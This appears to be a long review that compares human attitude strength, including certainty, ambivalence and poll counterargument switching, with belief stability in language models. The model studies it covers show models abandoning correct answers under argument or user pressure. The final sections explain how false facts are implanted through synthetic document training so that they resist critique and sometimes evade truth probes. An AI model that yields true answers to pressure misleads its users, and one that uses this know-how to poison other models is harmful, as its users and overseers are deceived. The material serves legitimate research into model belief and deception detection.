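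The two kinds of certainty also have different effects on how people treat opponents. In the studies reported in *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style*, correctness, but not clarity, predicted how readily people sent competitive messages to someone who disagreed with them.

Berger found that repeated expression left certainty unchanged, while Petrocelli and colleagues found that it raised clarity. The distinction between clarity and correctness might reconcile these results if Berger's questions mainly captured correctness. The distinction also makes it harder to interpret experiments that use repetition to make attitudes more accessible. Repetition may also make attitudes more extreme, as Downing and colleagues argued, and it apparently makes them clearer, so any of the three changes could explain what people do next.

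Rucker and colleagues treat certainty as a second judgment, in which a person who has evaluated something assesses whether that evaluation is right. They conclude that certainty, unlike knowledge or accessibility, has no objective measure. Petty, Siev and Briñol's later review disagrees, holding that researchers can measure every strength-related property both objectively and subjectively. A 2002 experiment by Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty shows why the second judgment needs separate attention. Everyone argued against the same message, but some people were told its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Nobody's attitude moved toward the message, but people who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain than those who thought they had resisted weak ones.

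### When certainty makes an attitude weaker

In three experiments reported in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) changed how certain people felt about their attitudes. Greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion, but it made ambivalent attitudes, in which a person has both favorable and unfavorable reactions to the same thing, less resistant. The results fit the hypothesis that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, rather than psychologists' long-held assumption that certainty makes any attitude more resistant.

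Koriat and Adiv's sampling model helps explain this. A person with mixed considerations may happen to recall mostly favorable ones on Monday and mostly unfavorable ones on Friday. If they doubt these thoughts, neither set will affect their reported attitude much. If they trust them, they will report a clearly favorable attitude on Monday and a clearly unfavorable one on Friday. People can be certain of a mixed attitude. Someone who has weighed both sides of an issue for years, for example, can be quite sure that both have merit.

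In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020) looked for the same pattern among registered voters in Florida. Interviewers asked them in early 1999 and again that June whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. Of the 418 people who answered both times, 75% gave the same answer and 10% crossed from one side to the other. The rest moved to, from or between "neutral" and "don't know". In the first interview, voters also rated how mixed their feelings and beliefs about abortion were, and how far they agreed that their views were "absolutely correct".

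When the analysis treated these ratings as separate influences, mixed feelings predicted who would change and certainty did not. Certainty did matter for some people, though a pollster who had asked only about certainty might have concluded that it was useless. Among voters whose feelings were relatively unmixed, each extra point of certainty on a five-point scale cut the odds of a changed answer by about 31%. Among those with relatively mixed feelings, each extra point raised the odds by about 13%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. On these estimates, greater certainty no longer lowers the odds of a changed answer once a person scores about 3.8 out of 5 for mixed feelings.

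Mixed feelings likewise mattered most among the most certain voters, for whom each extra point raised the odds of a changed answer by about 54%. Among relatively uncertain voters, the increase was 7%, which could again be due to chance.

In three earlier studies of college students, about organic food, alcohol and the presidential candidate Mitt Romney, Luttrell and colleagues had found a reversal: among ambivalent people, those who were more certain changed more. The Florida data show only a hint of this. Few people change their minds about abortion, and a choice among four answers can't register small movements, so the survey may have missed a reversal. Both sets of data support the claim that certainty does less to keep an attitude stable as ambivalence grows. The claim that certainty makes very ambivalent attitudes less stable is less well supported outside student samples.

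Ambivalence comes in two kinds too. The Florida interviewers also asked voters whether they felt "torn" about abortion, and the answers correlated only .46 with those about mixed feelings. Feeling torn predicted change as well, but about equally whether or not people were certain.

These findings are a problem for any score that simply adds the indicators together. Such a score always counts certainty toward strength, but when a person is ambivalent, certainty may not count toward it at all. Petty, Siev and Briñol add that some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones, and that people sometimes act more extremely when their attitudes are weak, to restore a sense of certainty that someone has threatened.

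### Three measures of a model's confidence

Researchers can likewise estimate a language model's confidence in several ways. They can ask the model how sure it is, read the probability it assigns to its answer, or sample many answers and count how often they agree. The way models produce text gives reasons to expect these measures to differ.

Suppose a model answers in a single token and gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At the standard temperature, the setting that controls randomness, about 60% of its answers will be "yes", so agreement across samples is only a less precise estimate of the probability. But researchers can change the temperature without changing the model's underlying probabilities. At half the standard temperature, about 69% of the answers will be "yes", and at zero all of them will be. Agreement and probability are therefore distinct by Eaton and colleagues'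 test, because something can raise one without changing the other.

The probability of an answer and the agreement across runs can differ even more when a model reasons before it answers. For example, a model might reason its way to "yes" in six runs and to "no" in four. By the end of each run, its reasoning may make the conclusion almost inevitable, so that the final answer has a probability of 99% every time, even though agreement across runs is only 60%. These numbers are invented, but *The Cost of Reasoning* found this mechanism in models, which grew more confident because their own text had committed them to an answer.

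Stated confidence comes from asking the model a second question, and nothing in the way a model works guarantees that its reply will match either of the other measures. *Calibration Is Not Enough* showed that this reply has its own sensitivity to wording. Asking for a rating can also change how a model behaves afterwards, as it did in the experiment that asked for one before trying to persuade the models. Like human certainty, stated confidence is a further judgment about an answer, not a property of the answer. It also has the ambiguity that Petrocelli and colleagues found, since "How sure are you?" could refer to whether the model would give the same answer again or to whether the answer is true. Agreement across samples is evidence about the first, and can be perfect when the answer is false.

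The measures also differ in what they predict. In Huang and colleagues' study of shuffled categories, the support Qwen3-8B gave each category on its own predicted which answers would change much better than the probability of the answer it chose from the full list. A researcher with only the full-list probabilities would have thought nearly all the answers firm. Unanimous agreement can also mislead, since Xu and colleagues found that adding distracting context could change answers that had agreed every time.

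Ambivalence is one way to understand Huang and colleagues' result. A scale that runs from "against" to "for" gives the same middle score to a person with strong feelings on both sides and a person with none, so psychologists ask about favorable and unfavorable reactions separately. Probabilities over a list of options have a similar defect. They must add up to 100%, so when one option gets 95%, the others share the remaining 5%, however plausible the model would find each one alone. Having the model judge each option separately reveals its support for the rivals. Dies and colleagues describe the same kind of case, in which a model accepts "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Their measure of stability tests how well a belief's own probability predicts what happens to it when such rivals are taken as true.

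## Counterarguments: how often poll respondents and language models switch

Resistance to argument is one mark of a strong attitude. Pollsters test it by asking for an opinion, raising an objection, called a counterargument, to whatever answer the person gives, and then asking whether the person still holds that opinion.

In March 2017, a survey for the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health-policy organization, asked people whether they supported requiring all private health plans to cover maternity care. It then asked supporters how they would feel if they heard that some people would have to pay for benefits they did not use. It asked opponents how they would feel if they heard that, without the requirement, plans with maternity care would become unaffordable for some people who needed it. In response, 28% of supporters and 43% of opponents dropped their original answers, with some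 switching sides and others saying they didn't know or declining to answer.

In *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments*, Marshall (2018) searched a large archive of American polls and found 287 questions of this kind, dating from 1973 to 2018. On average, 38% of respondents switched, with a range of 2% to 86% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The rate varied surprisingly little by topic, averaging between 35% and 38% for health care, wars, pensions and world affairs, though it reached 50% for the federal budget.

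Asking a question again changes far fewer answers than raising an objection does. The students whom Koriat and Adiv questioned seven times repeated their first answer 94% of the time. They were answering yes or no in a laboratory and were not a national sample, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the switching in polls comes from the objections.

However, switching is not always a sign of a weak attitude. On the expectancy-value model, someone who supports the maternity rule because they think it costs nobody anything should oppose it if they learn otherwise, even if their values stay the same. Someone answering a question that begins "what if you heard" is also only saying what they would think in an imagined situation, so they may support the rule again the next morning.

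The switching rate depends on the counterargument as well as on the opinion. Marshall treats the rate as a measure of the counterargument, recommending 38% as a baseline for judging whether one is strong or weak. To measure how firmly people hold their opinions, a researcher has to give everyone the same counterargument, or at least ones of similar strength.

### What predicts switching in polls

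Marshall used a regression to test which features of a question were associated with more switching. Each counterargument that respondents had already heard on the same issue added about 4 points. Switching was 9 points higher in online surveys than in telephone interviews. People who had favored a proposal switched about 5 points more often than people who had opposed it, except on the maternity question. Switching was 6 points lower on questions about wars and 10 points lower on questions about retirement and Social Security, perhaps because people know these subjects better.

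Together, these effects are large. The regression predicts that 60% of people will switch if they favored a proposal on an unfamiliar topic late in an online survey and have already heard three objections. It predicts 21% for people who opposed something about a war early in a telephone survey and are hearing their first objection. But the regression explains only about a fifth of the variation between questions. Much of the rest presumably comes from how persuasive each objection was, which Marshall could measure only crudely, by recording whether it mentioned costs, health or a political figure.

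The effect of earlier counterarguments has at least two possible explanations. People may accumulate reasons to change their minds, or they may gradually infer that the interviewer expects them to. The polls can't separate these explanations, and the same ambiguity affects experiments that repeatedly challenge language models.

Attitude strength made less difference than one might expect. For 111 of the counterarguments, the survey had recorded whether people favored or opposed something "strongly" or "somewhat". People with strong opinions switched less often, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. By a rough calculation, if strong and moderate answers were equally common among the 111, an effect that barely met the 10% standard would be about 4 points, similar to the effect of hearing one more objection.

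This is weak evidence that strength matters, but it doesn't count for much against the idea either, because Marshall compared percentages from different questions with different objections, and that variation could easily hide a moderate effect. Earlier studies of political tolerance, which Marshall cites, found that people switched most often when their opinions were weak, poorly informed or conflicted. Those studies are probably a better guide to how individuals behave.

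### Slow answers and switching

People who are about to switch also tend to give their first answer more slowly. According to Mayerl's *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys* (2013), John Bassili and Joseph Fletcher developed much of the method for timing answers in telephone surveys. Their work on the subject includes a 1991 article. The Government of Canada's *Patent 2028566 Summary* describes an early experiment with such a method. The record lists no inventors, but the method and date suggest the experiment was theirs.

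An interviewer telephoned 246 university students and asked whether large companies should have quotas for hiring women or give women no special treatment. The interviewer then asked supporters of quotas whether they would feel the same even if quotas meant not hiring the best person for the job, and asked opponents whether they would feel the same even if women remained economically unequal. The interviewer started a clock on the last word of the first question, and a circuit attached to the telephone stopped it at the student's first sound.

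Students who kept their answers had taken an average of 1.7 seconds to give them, while those who switched had taken 2.8 seconds. Simple attitude questions elsewhere in the survey took between 1.4 and 2.0 seconds, so the students who kept their answers had answered a difficult question about as quickly as students usually answered simple ones.

The patent application concludes that the switchers had no settled attitude and made one up on the spot. That may be true, but Koriat and Adiv's sampling model predicts the same result for people who have thought about quotas and see merit in both sides. Their considerations conflict, so they answer slowly, and a reminder of one side is enough to change their answer.

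The groups' response times also overlap a lot, despite the difference in averages. If the groups were about the same size and their times followed a bell curve, the published test statistic would imply that a randomly chosen switcher was slower than a randomly chosen non-switcher about two-thirds of the time. That is useful to a campaign deciding which voters to call, but not enough to classify an individual.

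Response times were hard to measure reliably. The circuit gave usable times for only 53% of answers, partly because people said "um" before replying. The interviewer also timed each answer by pressing a key, which added about 0.6 seconds, and those times showed a significant difference only after the researchers removed extreme values. Mayerl recommends correcting for each person's general speed, which researchers can estimate from simple factual questions such as year of birth, but the patent application describes no such correction.

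Quick answers don't always come from strong attitudes. Mayerl found evidence that people who answer quickly are more inclined to agree with whatever a question proposes. In the quotas experiment, agreeing with the follow-up ("would you feel the same?") meant keeping the first answer, so someone who hurried through the interview saying yes would have seemed to hold a firm attitude. Still, the experiment's finding fits other research. Koriat and Adiv, citing a 1996 article by Bassili, count certainty and answer speed among the best predictors of how easily an attitude changes.

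### Arguing with language models

Experiments on language models follow the same procedure with different material. Researchers usually ask a question that has a right answer, keep only the cases where the model gets it right, and then argue for a wrong answer, so ideally the model would never switch. No one can say what the ideal switching rate is for a poll question about maternity coverage.

*Who Flips?* used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects. In one session, a model wrote an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. In a fresh session, the model answered the question and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. The researchers left out remarks such as "I think you're wrong" so that the model would respond to an argument rather than to a displeased user. In a second version, they added a note telling the model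 that it had written the argument in an earlier session.

The table gives the share of right answers that each model abandoned.

| Model | Anonymous argument | Same argument, described as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
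| Qwen 3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The note about authorship adds nothing to the case for the wrong answer, yet it raised switching in every model, by almost 19 points in one. Argument length had no consistent effect. The average switching rate was 48% for one-sentence arguments and 50% for ten-sentence arguments. The two smaller Qwen models switched more often after long arguments, while the steadiest models switched slightly less often.

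The quality of the argument affected how often models switched. Average switching rose from 50% to 62% when the researchers chose, for each question, the model's argument that had changed the most answers. GPT-5.1's rate rose only from 21% to 24%, which could be due to chance. In a separate analysis of arguments written by other models, which model was challenged accounted for 77% of the variation in switching, and which model wrote the argument accounted for 12%. The test therefore mostly measures a general trait of the model rather than the strength of particular beliefs.

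Averaged over models, switching also varied by subject, from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes. A model can check an arithmetic argument by redoing the sum, but a plausible case for another answer in ethics or law is easier to construct and harder to refute.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* applied more pressure, over up to four rounds. It tested GPT-4o-mini and five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, none of which were frontier models when the study appeared in January 2026. The 1,236 yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a statement was hateful. GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages, which relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. A model may reject an argument in its reply and still give a different answer when asked, so after each round the researchers asked the original question separately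 and kept this check out of the conversation.

On 72% of the questions, averaged over the three sets, GPT-4o-mini did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the messages used no special tactics. The figure for Llama 3.2 3B was 3.5%, and 82.5% of its changes came in the first round. These scores slightly overstate robustness because they count questions the model got wrong at the start as ones on which misinformation did not change its answer. The models were least robust on the medical questions, averaging 18%, compared with 44% on general knowledge and 38% on hateful statements.

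Larger models are often steadier than smaller ones from the same family, but not always. In *Who Flips?*, switching among the newer Qwen models fell from 64% at 4 billion parameters to 17.5% at 35 billion. In the persuasion study, however, Qwen 2.5 7B had an average robustness of 49%, compared with 33% for the version with ten times as many parameters. Most of that gap came from the hateful statements, and the larger model did slightly better on general knowledge.

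Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest commercial model in either is GPT-5.1, and *Who Flips?* turned off the models' extended reasoning, which users of current systems often leave on. The models differed widely and several newer ones were steady, so there is good reason not to apply these rates to today's frontier models. Huang and Zhang did test eleven frontier models, and found that the effect of pushback depended heavily on the model and on how close it was to undecided.

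### Why 38% and 49% are not comparable

*Who Flips?* reports an average switching rate of 49%, with GPT-5.1 at 23%. These figures do not show that models are a little more pliable than the public, or that GPT-5.1 is firmer than the average voter.

Marshall's 38% comes from asking many people about each policy and averaging over policies, so it measures how a population divides when it hears an objection. The 49% comes from asking each model about many facts and averaging over models, so it measures how many of a single model's answers change after an objection. A closer counterpart to the poll figure would be the share of different models, or of repeated samples from one model, that switch on the same question.

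The objections differ too. Pollsters choose considerations that campaigners use, and many are true or at least arguable, so switching may be reasonable for a respondent. The models in *Who Flips?* wrote arguments for answers known to be wrong, so switching in that test is always a mistake.

Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, asked questions somewhat closer to those in the polls. Only 20 of the 90 were factual, and the rest concerned ethics, safety, social norms or the model's description of itself. They then challenged the models' answers with philosophical arguments. For example, a model that had affirmed its commitment to avoiding harm read an argument that such a commitment is only a story that competing processes in the mind construct after the fact. The share of answers on which models yielded ranged from 23% for Nemotron 3 Super to 87% for Ministral 8B.

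But giving ground included partial concessions, and models completely abandoned their positions in only 1% to 12% of cases. Pollsters record only whether a respondent still holds the opinion, so neither of Au and Noronha's figures corresponds to Marshall's. It was also hard to distinguish holding firm from conceding a little. GPT-4o, which scored the answers, agreed with a human annotator on this distinction 78% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 70% of the time on a smaller set.

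Comparing which answers change within each group is more useful. If people change slow, hesitant or weakly held answers more often than other answers, researchers can ask whether a model's answers show a similar pattern.

### Which answers give way

*Who Flips?* found that the first answers a model later abandoned were longer and contained more hedging words than those it kept. Both differences were statistically significant, but the study gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how well length or hedging would predict which answers a model will abandon.

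Hedging resembles a person's report of uncertainty, except that the model hedges without being asked how sure it is. A long answer resembles a person's slow one. The finding that longer answers fail more often differs from the few earlier results on length and stability, which showed no link. Those results mostly concerned the reasoning that models write before answering, which was turned off for these models. The link could also come from the mix of questions. If models write at length about moral disputes and briefly about arithmetic, longer answers will fail more often even if an answer's length is unrelated to how committed the model is to it.

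After the challenge, the relation between length and firmness reversed. Responses averaged about 1,800 characters when a model held its position, compared with 1,150 when it switched. Disagreeing requires an explanation, whereas a model that switches can simply accept the argument in the challenge.

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, a model's stated confidence only roughly predicted whether its answer would change under persuasion. Answers with lower initial ratings were more likely to change, but even the answers that changed had started with high ratings. The trend in ratings may be more informative, since ratings fell from round to round before an answer changed but stayed high for answers that didn't change. Someone monitoring a conversation could treat a falling rating as a warning, though the persuasion would already have begun to work.

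Asking for the ratings lowered robustness in 12 of 18 combinations, but this is weak evidence of an effect, because 18 coin tosses produce at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. The size of some changes is better evidence. On the hateful statements, Qwen 2.5 7B's robustness dropped from 61% to 5% in the basic version of the test. But Mistral 7B's robustness rose by 36 points on general knowledge, so asking for the ratings did not always lower it.

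There is another reason to doubt the contrast with people, who become more resistant when they express an attitude repeatedly. A person remembers having stated a view, but the models apparently could not see their earlier ratings, because the checks were kept out of the conversation. Asking for a rating also changes the format of the question, which alone can alter a model's answer. Some of the drop may therefore be a response effect rather than a loss of resistance. The study suggests several other explanations, including that rating an answer exposes hidden doubts.

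### The wording of the pressure

In Marshall's data, switching was 8 points higher on questions by CBS News and the *New York Times* than on other pollsters' questions, and Marshall suspected that their wording was partly responsible. Researchers can test the effect of wording directly with language models by presenting the same false claim in different words.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, did so with three small open models, using facts that each model had stated correctly in two different wordings.

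The researchers began with a standard message that simply contradicted the model's answer. Two of them then each wrote six alternative messages, without having seen how the models would respond. Compared with the standard message, the alternatives lowered the rate at which models adopted the false answer by an average of 13 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for a DeepSeek R1 model with 8 billion parameters. Each researcher's messages lowered the rate for all three models.

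There were only 23 to 37 questions per model. Qwen's switch rate was 22 points lower with the least effective message than with the standard one, and 8 points higher with the most effective, a range of 11 questions out of 36. Even so, the average differences are large enough to show that these models would have seemed considerably more pliable to someone who used only the standard message than to someone who used the alternatives. No single wording gives the true rate, so a fair report would give the spread across many wordings.

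The timing of pressure can also affect how often a model switches. When Dutta and colleagues spread the same pressure over several messages instead of putting it all in the last one, Qwen adopted the false answer 27 points more often. The other two models showed no reliable difference.

How a user expresses a false belief also affects whether a model goes along with it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It*, compared 17 ways of expressing a belief, which differed in features such as tone, how certain the user sounded, and whether the user asserted or presupposed the claim. Some forms were consistently more persuasive than others across 16 models. Larger models generally followed the user less than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions generally did so less than their base versions.

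Differences between broad types of argument are less well established. Au and Noronha sorted their philosophical objections into four types: attacks on knowledge, on values, on the authority of the model's reasoning and on its identity. They report that the types produce distinct patterns, but in their main single-message test only DeepSeek V3.1 responded significantly differently to the four. It yielded to 77% of the attacks on authority and to 30% to 39% of each other type. A difference that large would arise by chance 0.7% of the time, but this was one of eight such tests, which weakens the evidence.

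Results from the longer conversations give a better reason for caution about a single score. Nemotron was the steadiest model after one objection, but it got worse in 32% of cases when a second philosophical argument followed. Mistral Small yielded more than twice as often at first, but after the second argument it got worse in only 5% of cases and recovered in 51%.

### What remains after a switch

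Marshall's polls can't show whether people who switched still held their new opinion a week later. Dutta and colleagues ran a similar test on language models by saving each conversation at the point where a model adopted a false answer, then asking again.

Under four rounds of pressure, Llama 3.2 3B adopted false answers to 96% of the questions it had known, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so for 93%. When asked again in the same conversation, Llama gave the right answer in only 24 of 300 cases, while the DeepSeek model gave it in all 62. The DeepSeek model had apparently conceded only for a moment, while Llama continued to answer as if the false claim were true, a difference that the switching rates alone don't show.

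Llama also retained the facts, answering 267 of the 300 questions correctly in a new conversation. The follow-up questions were not worded identically, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on 46 other cases with the same final question. Llama got 16 right when the conversation included the whole argument and 42 right when it contained only the original question and a neutral reply.

A model's answers can be persistent without being resistant to argument, because an argument does not alter what the model learned in training. Llama reliably stated these facts when nobody objected, but an objection reliably made it drop them for the rest of the conversation.

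### Training a model to resist

Developers can also add resistance. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, the researchers collected questions on which models had given way, trained each model on 400 of them to recognize persuasive tactics and keep its answer, and tested it on 100 more. They also tried instructing the untrained models to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows robustness under each condition.

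| Model | No intervention | Instruction only | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

After training, GPT-4o-mini almost never switched, but the Llama models switched about as often as before. Part of the difference may come from the training method, since the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the open models with a technique that adjusts only a small number of added parameters.

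A one-sentence instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness by 35 points without teaching it anything about medicine or general knowledge. The instruction probably changed how the model treats objections in general, rather than making it believe hundreds of separate facts more firmly. The same may be true of much of the training effect, and of the differences between models that developers have trained in different ways. A high resistance score can therefore reflect either firm beliefs or a policy of not backing down.

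One way to tell a firm but reasonable belief from stubbornness is to offer the model sound corrections along with false ones. A model with a reasonable belief should accept only the sound ones, while a stubborn model will reject both. Dutta and colleagues tried a safeguard that shows how easily stubbornness can be mistaken for reasonable firmness. Whenever a model reversed an answer, the safeguard repeated the question in two fresh conversations and returned the result only if the two agreed. Cases in which a model persisted in a false answer fell from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction had been right, the number of correct final answers also fell, from 163 in 200 to none.

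## Implanted facts: measuring how deeply a model holds something false

An instruction not to back down can make a model's answers look firm, so resistance to argument isn't enough to show belief. Researchers can also implant a false belief in a model and look for its effects. They then know exactly what the claim was and how the model learned it, whereas they don't know how it learned an ordinary fact such as the boiling point of water. They can also put the same questions to an unaltered copy of the model.

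In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in language models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to measure belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. For each fact, they wrote a short account of a world in which it was true, with made-up supporting details.

Those details make the implanted fact easy to trace. One account credits Dr. Elena Marconi with discovering in 2018 that traders unconsciously favor prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The discovery is fictional, so a model that cites Marconi's research while repairing a trading program must have learned about it from the implanted fact.

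### Three ways to implant a fact

The simplest way to implant a false fact is with a prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation), each as convincing as possible, and used whichever worked best. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has no effect once it is removed.

A direct edit changes the parameters in one place. The researchers used AlphaEdit to look for the layer that holds an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F, and alter that layer so that the same words lead to 450°F. Such methods suit short substitutions, so the researchers had to break each account into many one-sentence edits.

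Synthetic document training is closer to how models learn ordinary facts. A language model writes 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, and the researchers train the target model on them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one fact cost about $80. Slocum and colleagues adapted this from an earlier method by Rowan Wang and colleagues, and other safety researchers now use it. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes adjustments to the standard method.

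The method's success depended heavily on how plausible the fact was.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious (9 facts) | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | Often gave way under critique; strict probes detected it |
| Subtle (5) | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges; strict probes detected it |
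| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff (5) | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly survived challenges; strict probes missed 3 of 5 |
| Event after the cutoff (5) | A 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | Mostly survived challenges; strict probes missed all of them |

The results for events after the cutoff are the least impressive. The real events were surprising, so the unaltered model already rated many of the false versions as more plausible. The training also didn't have to overcome any existing knowledge of the events.

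Slocum and colleagues tried to predict from the unaltered model which facts would be implanted successfully. The probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests. Its rating of each fact's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor. This resembles Bassili's finding that operative measures predicted stability better than self-reports, though 24 facts are too few to establish a general rule.

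### Using the fact

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that belief in related tasks as well as state it when asked. Slocum and colleagues called this generality, one part of belief depth, and tested it with practical tasks, questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates. For example, they asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and work out a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. To work out the budget, a model has to consider how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

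Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents passed these tests for most facts, although practical tasks exposed weaknesses with the egregious ones. Directly edited models mostly failed. When asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the prompted and document-trained models recommended them and cited the fictional research on Fibonacci prices, while the edited model discussed both sides without mentioning the research. Some effects of document training extended far beyond the content of the documents. Training on the false law of gravity changed models' estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents also gave answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean that were consistent with the false facts.

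Generality corresponds to one half of the definition of a strong attitude, its effect on thought and behavior. Direct questions can miss this effect in models, as they can in people. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied their diversity. Models trained on paraphrases of a single account did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to use the fact in other contexts. Reciting a fact and using it therefore have partly different causes. Eaton and colleagues wanted this kind of evidence before treating two indicators as distinct.

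A fact can also come up too readily. Models tended to mention the implanted fact in conversations that had little to do with it unless training included the web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document, which the researchers left out of the training objective. When told that they had recently been trained on something false and asked what it was, these models sometimes named the right topic. But they named it about as often when told that the information was true, so they apparently had not detected that it was false. The topic was just prominent in whatever they were processing, which is close to what psychologists mean by accessibility and is different from treating the claim as true.

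### Surviving a challenge

Robustness, the second part of belief depth, corresponds to resistance. Prompting and synthetic documents differed much more clearly in robustness than in generality. In one test, the researchers told both kinds of model that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained model still said the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly said voters had rejected it. Across all the facts, the warning lowered belief only slightly in document-trained models but substantially in prompted ones.

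The researchers also had Claude argue against each fact over four turns. Document-trained models usually defended their claims and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, while prompted models often gave way. An AI judge decided whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded answers that it found ambiguous, so the results may not count a model that became vague under pressure. In the debate about Kansas, for example, the prompted model apologized and admitted that its story didn't add up, but never said that the amendment had failed.

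Implanting failed mainly on egregiously false facts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a passage that stated it. Similarly, people strongly endorsed the cultural truisms until someone questioned them, although here the model raised the objection itself. Answering yes or no to whether the model believed the law would mean ignoring either its physics solutions or its critique.

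Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. It reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases for any kind of fact. When it did, it usually moved toward whichever claim seemed more likely to the model, which was the truth for egregious facts and the falsehood for plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not encourage models to question what they firmly believe, and that future training might. The largest models they tested held implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones did, but even the most capable of these, GPT-4.1, is well behind today's best models.

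Evidence was more effective than argument at changing the models' answers. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models often abandoned the false fact. The researchers also gave the unaltered model search results that supported the falsehood, and for most kinds of fact it abandoned the truth about as readily. The implanted facts were therefore fragile in this test, but generally no more so than the model's genuine knowledge. Being able to make this comparison is one of the main advantages of implanting facts. A researcher who tested only the false facts could easily have mistaken a general tendency to trust authoritative-looking sources for a lack of belief.

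### Looking inside the model

The third part of belief depth is whether a model represents an implanted fact internally the way it represents true statements. None of the four marks of a strong attitude corresponds to this, and the closest counterpart in the human research is the operative measure.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 statements that put companies, artists, plants and other things in the right or wrong category, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe tended to classify the false fact as true and the real one as false, except for the most egregious facts.

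Prompted models passed the test but gave up the facts when challenged, which is a reason to doubt the test. An ordinary truth probe may respond to what the current text supports as well as to what the model has learned. Consistent with this, telling the models to scrutinize their beliefs lowered the probe's readings more for prompted facts than for trained ones. Anyone who uses probes to measure belief, as Dies and colleagues do, has to consider whether the probe is detecting support from the text or what the model has learned.

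In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they hadn't touched. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. Because the training included implanted truths, a probe could not succeed merely by recognizing which facts were implanted. The probes still detected every egregious and subtle falsehood implanted through documents. They missed only falsehoods about events near the cutoff, including all those about events after it.

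A probe's ability to detect implanted facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, though. The researchers found that one such probe relied partly on signs of normality. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have been detecting their style. It also relied on signs of hypothetical "what if" scenarios. This second finding is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the model may represent some implanted facts somewhat as it represents suppositions.

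### Believing or playing the part

Supposing that a claim is true is close to pretending to believe it, and the main objection to all the behavioral tests is that the model may be pretending. An actor playing a flat-earther can answer questions in character, draw out the consequences and argue with skeptics, and language models are good at this too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that implanting a claim does not avoid the problem. Researchers know which claim they trained into the model, but they have to test whether the model believes it with the same methods they would use for any other belief, and role-play can distort the results just as easily.

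Slocum and colleagues tested the objection by telling an unaltered model to pretend a false account was true. It scored well on direct and multiple-choice questions, so those tests cannot distinguish belief from pretense. But its score fell when also told to scrutinize its reasoning, whereas the document-trained models mostly kept their answers. The researchers took this as evidence that document training does more than teach a model to pretend.

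A skeptic could call the comparison unfair. The pretending model's prompt includes the information that the account is false, which the model can use when someone asks for the truth. A model that had learned a role from 40,000 documents would have no such reminder and might keep playing it for longer.

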